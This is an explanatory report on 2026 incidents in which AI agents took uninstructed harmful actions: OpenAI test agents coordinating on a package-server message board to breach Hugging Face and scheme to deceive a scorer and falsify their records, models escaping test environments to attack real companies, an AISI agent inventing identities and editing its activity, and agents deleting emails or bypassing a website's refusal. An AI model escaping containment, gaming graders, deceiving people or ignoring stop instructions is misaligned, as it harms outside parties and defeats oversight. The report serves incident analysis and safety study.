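# Unintended harmful actions by general-purpose AI agents: responsibility, attribution and incident reporting

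## What an agent is, and what it means for its action to be unintended

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to tools that let it act on other computers, such as a web browser, a means of running code, or accounts with their passwords. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent chooses its own steps towards it. In 2026, agents working on ordinary tasks or on tests took steps that affected outsiders and that nobody had told them to take. The most serious case known so far came in July, when agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lawyers, security agencies and AI companies now disagree about what follows when nobody intended the harm. They disagree partly because "intent" can refer to what the maker of the model wanted, what the person running it asked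 for, or what the agent was evidently working towards.

### How an agent works

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model and two layers of ordinary software. The model takes in text and produces text. A "harness" turns that output into actions, such as opening a page or running a command, and returns the results to the model as new input. A "scaffold" supplies tools, a memory and access to outside services. These parts become an agent once they run in a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result and plans again. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run in loops, but the language model makes an agent general-purpose, so that the same agent can sort a mailbox and then repair a program.

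The loop accounts for much of an agent's usefulness and much of the trouble it causes. A fixed script stops when it reaches a locked page, whereas an agent can try another route. Developers train models to do this by rewarding them on tasks whose results a program can check. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, that developers train some agents to be highly persistent, that people sometimes give them impossible tasks, and that in some of those cases the agents have looked for ways to cheat.

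A harness can also restrain an agent by pausing for a person's approval before certain actions. This pause is built into the software, whereas an instruction to ask first is just part of the text the model processes.

Six cyber security agencies from five countries, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), list the pursuit of "underspecified objectives" as one feature that distinguishes agents from earlier language-model systems. It also distinguishes them from malware, which people write to do harm. An analyst can usually find the harmful function in malware's code and infer what its author wanted, but an agent's code seldom contains such evidence. Conventional software follows predetermined instructions, as Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* explains, but an agent forms its plan while it works and may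 change it in response to what it encounters.

It can be hard to tell from the program alone what an agent is being used for. People install OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage their mail and calendars, but according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), attackers with suspected links to China used it and other open tools against the Taiwanese government's systems in July. However, attackers also build language models into software made for attack, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns in separate guidance. In that case, the purpose is clear from the surrounding software, even if the model fills in the steps.

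### Who stands behind an agent

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator starts the agent and gives it its task, tools and access. One company often fills both roles, since developers run large numbers of agents to train and test them. An outside evaluator tests a model that somebody else developed. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is the operator of the agents it runs.

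The user is whoever makes the request. The definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) covers any entity, human or AI, that issues the initial request, so one agent can be the user of another. A person who runs an assistant on a home computer is both user and operator. When a customer messages an airline's support agent, the customer is only the user, and the airline is the operator.

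Affected parties are the outside people and organisations whose systems or interests the agent's action touches. They can include people who gave the agent no instructions or access, such as a gym customer in a case from August. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), relaying a report by ABC News, described an assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The agent made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system, reserved classes further ahead than the gym permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not undo the removal.

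A failure can also arise between roles, so that neither the instruction nor the model alone accounts for it. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga recounts that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

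Reid and colleagues define an agent's "principal" as the person or organisation on whose authority it acts and to whom its actions are ultimately attributed. The definition is convenient, but it assumes that the principal is responsible even when the agent exceeds its authority, which is disputed and has to be argued for.

### The purpose, the instruction and the goal pursued

Developers of a general-purpose model have a broad aim for it, which is to follow instructions usefully, within limits. Maarten Sap, who works on language technologies at Carnegie Mellon, told Tuquero that developers train models to follow users' instructions, but that those instructions sometimes conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into systems.

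The operator's instruction is narrower and usually exists as text, so it is the easiest of the three to check. Like instructions between people, it is also incomplete. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, argued to Live Science that much apparent autonomy is an agent filling in details that people left out. He has a point, but an agent may also act against its instruction even when the instruction is complete.

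A reader has to infer an agent's goal from its transcript, which records its actions, their results and its written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and these often show what the agent was aiming to do. Calling this goal an intention is shorthand. Reid and colleagues use "planning" to mean output that we would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they expressly do not imply human-like understanding, intent or moral agency. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared an agent that does harm to a chess program that beats him, since each is a program pursuing its objectives. We can therefore ask what goal an agent was pursuing without first deciding whether it has a mind.

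In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had connected it to her real inbox after it worked well for weeks on a small test one. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The agent afterwards apologised and promised that it would not happen again, as IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* records; such a promise is only more generated text and adds no new check to the software.

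Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the real inbox was too large for the safeguard that had worked in the trial, and that the problem was "compaction". A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session's history nears that limit, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. If the summary keeps the task but omits the condition attached to it, the agent goes on working without the condition.

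Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In each of 100 sessions, they asked an agent running on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it not to act until they said so. The agent could list, read and delete messages. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the software compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

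| | Before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, rule restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with unapproved deletions | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries omitted it (about 37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it. In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

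This makes the explanation of Yue's case plausible but doesn't prove it, because the experiment reproduced the situation, not her machine. Forgetting also doesn't explain everything, since 13 sessions still ended in unapproved deletions when the rule was restated in the first message after compaction. Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate program that extracts such conditions and attaches them to the summary unchanged. It preserved over 90% of them in each of three kinds of long session, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction methods.

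Whether the deletions were intended depends on which of the three meanings of intent is used. Deletion as such fell within the developers' purpose, since clearing inboxes is the first thing that OpenClaw's website advertises. But it went against Yue's instruction. In the session with the recast summary, it was also what the agent's working goal required.

In that case, a clear instruction was lost, but an agent can also misread a vague instruction from the start. In an experiment in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), the whole prompt was "Protect the environment", and the agent deleted some of the files in its workspace. The audit suggests that the agent may have taken "environment" to mean the computing environment, and that a memory full of earlier file-handling tasks probably made this reading more likely. In the gym case, the agent understood the user's goal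 but pursued it in a way the user had not approved.

### Misuse, hijacking and uninstructed action

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes through an agent. Il Foglio recounts a campaign, which Anthropic described in 2025, in which a Chinese group had AI carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work while humans selected the targets. Despite the high degree of automation, this was still misuse because the people in charge intended the harm.

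In a hijacking, which security specialists call prompt injection, an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that induces a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The operator did not intend the download, but the attacker did, and investigators could in principle identify the attacker.

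An uninstructed action is one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. Three US agencies adopted this test in October 2026 when they defined a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action that breaches the limits on an agent's task or its oversight. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, their guidance treats actions that result from prompt injection or a backdoor hidden in the model as instructed. An agent that follows text planted by an attacker is therefore acting on instructions, even though its operator would have objected.

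A real episode can fall into more than one category. Il Foglio mentions a session observed by Unit 42 security researchers in which a model tried and failed to exploit a particular weakness, rated the target as low-value and went looking for a better one. No human had asked it to change targets. If a person with hostile aims had started it, the episode was misuse that included an uninstructed action, and an investigator would have to separate the two.

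Whether an action is unintended also depends on the roles of the people involved. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to do both. The user intended the deletion but had no authority to request it, and the organisation operating the agent did not want it.

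An unintended action can still be foreseeable. The same US guidance advises organisations to design their controls in the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so an operator can have good reason to expect a break-in it did not want.

### Unauthorised access and attribution

Unauthorised access means entering a computer system without permission from whoever controls it, or going further into it than that permission allows. An exposed credential (a password, key or token that grants access) or a software flaw may make entry possible, but being able to enter does not mean having permission.

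An agent's actions are subject to two separate permissions. The operator decides what the agent may do on its behalf, and the owner of each outside system decides what visitors may do there. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, observes that an account may be entitled to use a tool even though the task does not authorise every use of it. For example, permission to inspect code does not include permission to contact the people who maintain it. Yue's agent disobeyed her instruction but did not gain unauthorised access, because she had given it access to the mailbox herself. In the gym case, the user had no authority to remove another customer, so a request to do so would not have authorised the agent to do it. Whether unauthorised access is also a crime often depends on what a human or corporate defendant intended, knew or disregarded.

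Before anyone can be held to account for an agent's action, someone has to establish whose agent it was, which is called attribution. In a network, this involves three questions: which machine the action came from, which person or organisation was running that machine or the agent on it, and whether a state was behind that organisation. Answering one question does not answer the next. Investigators may trace a network address to a rented server, and the server to a company, and still not know whether the company acted for a government, for itself, or without any idea of what its agent was doing.

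The last possibility is unfamiliar. Hugging Face took days to detect the July intrusion, and OpenAI took even longer to realise that its own agents were behind it. In an interview that Tuquero quotes, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that people associate cyberattacks with nation states and hacker groups, not with a company like OpenAI. The Taiwanese case from the same month fits that picture much better, since the target was a government and the intrusion had suspected links to China. Taipei confirmed the intrusion in mid-August but did not name a culprit.

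## How a security test became an attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that serve its users. The test measured how well the agents could hack, and OpenAI had told them to attack programs inside a test environment. Nobody had told them to leave that environment, so the attack on Hugging Face was uninstructed.

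Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the records.

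According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process the datasets that users upload, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials, some internal data, and administrator-level access to one group of servers.

The attack began with tasks that agents could not complete. The same problem had occurred two months earlier in a task unrelated to hacking.

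### A spreadsheet with missing files

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. According to OpenAI, the agent reasoned about the problem at length and then tried to break into one of the few services it could reach, an internal server that supplied software packages. That server could connect to the internet. The attempt failed, but it left a file on the server.

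When the links in the spreadsheet didn't open, the agent looked for another way to reach them, whereas a person would probably have told somebody. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything in this case, so the instruction to hack cannot fully explain what happened in July.

Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the package server asking them to upload it. On 13 May, a third agent, which had controlled internet access, needed the same file. It searched Hugging Face because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there. It used a Hugging Face user's access token that was already publicly exposed.

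Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By early July, the agents' traffic was so heavy that the server stopped working. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The people leading the response did not yet know what the messages had been for. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July.

### The test and its impossible tasks

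The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly restricted agents to the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another route.

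To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards. It switched off the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests in its products. The agents also ran without its products' system prompts (standing instructions) and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before the software carries them out.

Two models took part in the attack. One was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model.

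Some of the tasks had no solution. A real flaw may give an attacker nothing useful, and the people who compile such tests cannot always tell which flaws these are. Wijk and colleagues relay an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, so the two figures need not agree.

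OpenAI then compared the 198 unsolved tasks with the July messages. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which is good evidence that the agents who asked for help there were mostly the ones who were stuck.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

Because the tasks concerned flaws in existing software, agents that got stuck often thought of downloading another version of the program or looking for instructions online. Both ideas led them to the package server. On 8 July, agents found new ways to reach the internet through it and to leave each other messages.

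The agent that started the main message board later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible, because the program discarded the only output that the flaw affected. It had also noticed other agents using the same server, so it posted a request for ideas. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. They could have submitted it and received full marks, since OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained the flag. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and therefore expected a scorer to examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without attacking the target. They began trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it, including by falsifying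 the record of their own actions.

This became a large joint project. A second agent, which had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger computing budget, took over PHASEONE10841's notes and assigned work to other agents. Some experiments risked wrecking the task of the agent that ran them, so agents recruited others that had little budget left. Several of these recruits crashed or ended their own runs while passing the results to the rest.

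On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found that Hugging Face, where many researchers store such material, hosted a restricted dataset with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The records might contain something useful, so PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. That day, agents also took control of a CyberGym application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application gave them a more convenient route to the internet, and they later used it as a base for the attack.

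On 10 July, an agent found exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. At this point, some agents were still requesting access to restricted datasets, and a few requests succeeded. Other agents received no reply, or wanted data they had no way to request.

Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found a flaw in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets, and used it to obtain credentials for Hugging Face's own production systems. Another agent repeated the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

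That afternoon, an agent ran its first commands on a Hugging Face machine. OpenAI reports that the agents went from one worker to administrator-level control in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They used this access to collect more credentials, including some for Hugging Face's internal network and its staff messaging system.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, but they could not establish which. The remaining agents carried on into 13 July, when they downloaded the private code. They also altered one private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which never reached production. Hugging Face shut them out the same day.

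In a 28 July update to its first statement on the case, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also entered four accounts on four outside services besides Hugging Face, using exposed credentials. Agents continued to attack OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. They had broken into another company largely because of a check that OpenAI's scoring program did not make.

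### Were the agents after the answers or the scorer?

The first accounts described the attack as a theft of test answers. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, and that all the evidence suggested they were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also reported that the models had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark.

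In August, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. To test this, they had AI agents label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. Each agent could be given more than one motive label.

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
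|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code, or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agents had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30%.

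These figures are less precise than they look. The two leading motives overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how a scorer had treated it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, assigned the labels, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them carefully. Many agents had no definite plan and joined in hoping to find something useful.

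A better reason to accept the METR finding is that many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution and already had a way to produce the flag. An agent in that position has little reason to steal an answer, but it has a strong reason to check whether the scorer will accept the one it has.

OpenAI combined its first account with this one. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the METR findings, the company still calls the search for solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also acknowledges that in many cases agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the scorer.

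The two explanations may partly apply to different days. According to Wijk and colleagues, most messages in the board's first hours were about valid solutions to the tasks. By 10 July, most were about ways to trick the scorer. Agents could have gone online to look for answers and then stayed online to investigate the scorer.

The damage to Hugging Face was the same whether the agents attacked to get the answers or to understand the scorer. The difference matters more for preventing a similar attack, because storing the answers somewhere safer would have removed much of the reason for this one only in the first case.

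### Rewards and persistence

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The program can reward only what it can check, so a model can get a high score in a way the task's designers did not want. This is called reward hacking. OpenAI described an example about ten years ago, in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race.

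The "Lessons for Alignment" section of OpenAI's technical report gives two more recent examples, both from the training of models involved in the incident. One agent had to recreate a software library it couldn't see. It could only send test inputs to the original and compare the results. The agent found a flaw in this arrangement, obtained the original and copied it into its answer. The copy matched, so the agent received its reward.

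The other agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a local copy of a social media site, but the site's interface had no setting for the time. The agent explored the machine it was running on, gained full control of it and changed the time directly. It was also rewarded. This case resembles the spreadsheet task, except that the intrusion worked. Broken tasks like this can be harmful in training because only an agent that exceeds its limits can complete them, and the reward then makes similar behaviour more likely.

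OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on. That fits the explanation but does not prove that the training caused the attack, and OpenAI says only that it "may have contributed". The habit is also not easy to train away, because most of the cheating OpenAI saw consisted of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code, and for many real tasks the user wants an efficient shortcut.

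OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and diligent, which made the problem worse. Agents need these qualities for long, difficult work, but an agent that keeps working on an impossible task runs out of permitted approaches, and those that remain are increasingly ones it should not use.

To measure its models' maximum ability, OpenAI gave some agents computing budgets that allowed far more reasoning than its products do, and some ran for days. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe the test environment and eventually join the message board. Agents with unsolvable tasks also tend to work for longer, which makes the 93% figure harder to interpret because the effects of task difficulty and working time are hard to separate.

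OpenAI describes the ExploitGym tasks as difficult ones "without a safe exit". In response, it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. In May, such a grader would have rewarded the agent for reporting that it couldn't open the files.

### Shared information and weak isolation

Most of the agents had separate tasks and OpenAI meant them to work alone, but the message board let them build on each other's work. An agent could post a credential or a method before its run ended, and hundreds of others could use it afterwards. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though they did not run experiments to test this.

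Agents probably learned to communicate in this way during training. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. OpenAI found that, in rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channel, and that training reinforced this too. The research model was also trained in the same period as the first message board. In one of its training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

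Agents picked up goals from one another as well as information. OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust requests from other agents. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and the agents often worked badly together, interfering with one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

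Over 90% of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted as active on the board during the attack joined in, but these agents may not all have been obedient before they found it. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, only about 1,200 of them used the board, and those that found it were often already looking for a way around their task. The board certainly made them more capable, but it is harder to say how much it changed what they were willing to do.

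None of this would have reached Hugging Face if the test environment had contained the agents. They had no direct connection to the internet, but they shared a package server that did, so their isolation depended on that server having no exploitable flaws. It had several, including some that were previously unknown. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, it closed the route that agents had used to gain administrator access, but within days agents had found other ways to misuse the new server.

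The missing safeguards also made a difference, but the only evidence of how much comes from OpenAI. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of what it was without them. If this result holds up, the agents' conduct depended heavily on how their operator had set them up.

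OpenAI also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then tuned its monitoring to recognise this kind of behaviour for its own investigation.

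OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The scale was exceptional, but the individual factors are harder to call rare. The ExploitGym paper estimates that about a third of its targets were impossible to exploit, OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

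## Other incidents of 2026 and their different causes

The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, but most of the cases in the table below involved a single agent, and some began with a task unrelated to hacking. "Harm found" means the harm that the operator or the affected party has reported so far.

| System | Task | Cause | Affected party | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
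| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Security test | Test wrongly left online; model assumed a real company was part of it | A company with the same name as the fictional target | Credentials and user data taken, records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Security test | Test wrongly left online; model wrote that the internet was simulated | 15 systems, one of them at a security company | Malicious code ran; credentials taken and a database entered |
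| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Security test | Test wrongly left online; model took the internet for a replica | One company | Application broken into |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Security test | Test wrongly left online; model could not abandon the task | A third party | Settings changed, personal information read |
| Gemini (Google) | Security test | Model got out of the test environment | Three companies | Systems entered |
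| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, run by the UK AI Security Institute | Security test | Internet deliberately available; hard and sometimes misdescribed task | An open-source project and GitHub users | No lasting harm; the most serious attempts failed |
| OpenAI agent | Research on medical spending | A website refused access | Australian government | Statistics and internal file names accessed |
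| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | Sample tasks on random web pages | Instructions did not forbid submitting forms | Philadelphia police | False tip, caught as spam |

The causes overlap. A model can attack a real company during a test only if it can reach the company and treats it as a target. A faulty test environment explains how the model reached the company but not why it attacked.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

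After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own security tests. It found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

In each test, the model received a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not limit where it could search. The testing firm Irregular had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the machines able to reach the live internet. Anthropic's models found an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws in a package server to get online.

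One fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and attacked it. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually wrote that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install most Python software. It expected the fictional company's computers to install the package. It needed an account to publish, and it spent part of the run trying and failing to find money for a phone number to register with. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for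 malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from the scanner to get further into the security company's systems. According to Anthropic, the model didn't know that this company existed when it uploaded the package.

An internal research model could not reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after finding that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

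Anthropic said in July that the incidents happened because the models had a false belief about where they were. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. There were good reasons for this view, because the prompt had told the models that they were offline, and security tests often include realistic details, so a convincing target is not necessarily a real company.

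In September, Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment that withdrew part of this explanation. Anthropic now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

The main evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, changed the information it saw, and observed whether it acted differently. When they strengthened the evidence that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

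The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result of its actions during the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the original had been. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so less well when a correct interpretation would have meant giving up on the task. Early in its run, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

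The false belief therefore explains much less of what Mythos 5 did than Anthropic first thought. Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. It went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer prompt might well have prevented that incident. The research model looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped by itself, but when researchers reran its transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic concedes that the stop may have been a "lucky outcome".

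The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. The July search had missed a batch of transcripts, and SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Anthropic came across them in August while compiling material for METR, which is investigating all four cases. According to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the model gained administrator access, altered settings and read personal information. It had tried to abandon the task after realising that its target was unreachable, but it had no way to do so. OpenAI described the same lack of a safe exit in its ExploitGym tasks.

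The same outside partner had built all four tests, and each had the same kind of configuration error, which neither company had noticed. Anthropic says checking the connections before the tests or watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

In a comparable case in May, one of Google's Gemini models gained access to the systems of three real companies during a security test, according to the Ukrainian news site bzh.life (2026). The site says people regard this as the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems by itself. Anthropic's January incident came earlier, although Anthropic did not discover it until August.

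### A test with the internet deliberately available

On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, where programmers share code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

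AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the internet access was deliberate. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also contrasts this deliberate access with Anthropic's own incidents, in which the connection was a mistake.

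The agents had to solve a challenge on a cyber range, a network built to simulate a real one. AISI tested seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It found 19 actions in total, across 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and onto the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent researched the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found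 and reused the accounts it had left behind. Something similar had happened on a larger scale on OpenAI's package server earlier in the month.

AISI attributes the behavior partly to the agent's persistence in searching for a way to reach its goal. The task was also hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed without leaving the intended scope. The mistake made these runs resemble the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but it doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

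The agents had no instructions against deceiving people or using the internet for anything besides downloading tools. AISI had not thought that models with alignment training clearly needed such instructions. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

It is still uncertain how far the agents thought they were in a fictional exercise. AISI says its findings so far are mixed. That caution seems sensible given Anthropic's experience with its July report.

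AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. This was partly luck, as a member of the public who was suspicious of some of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer read the proposed change carefully. AISI says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance, which makes these cases near misses. A second testing firm reported further examples on the day AISI published its findings, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

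### Research tasks that met a refusal

All the cases so far began with an instruction to attack something. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics, mainly for researchers, about Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first used the site normally. When the site denied it access to certain information, the agent found a way around the restriction. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there were blocks "telling the AI agent, 'no'", and that the agent had not accepted this. The agent reached both public and non-public files.

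The agent behaved much like the one with the spreadsheet in May, which also looked for another route when its access was blocked, but this time the obstacle belonged to somebody else. A website's refusal indicates what its owner permits, but an agent that has learned to keep trying may treat it like a broken link.

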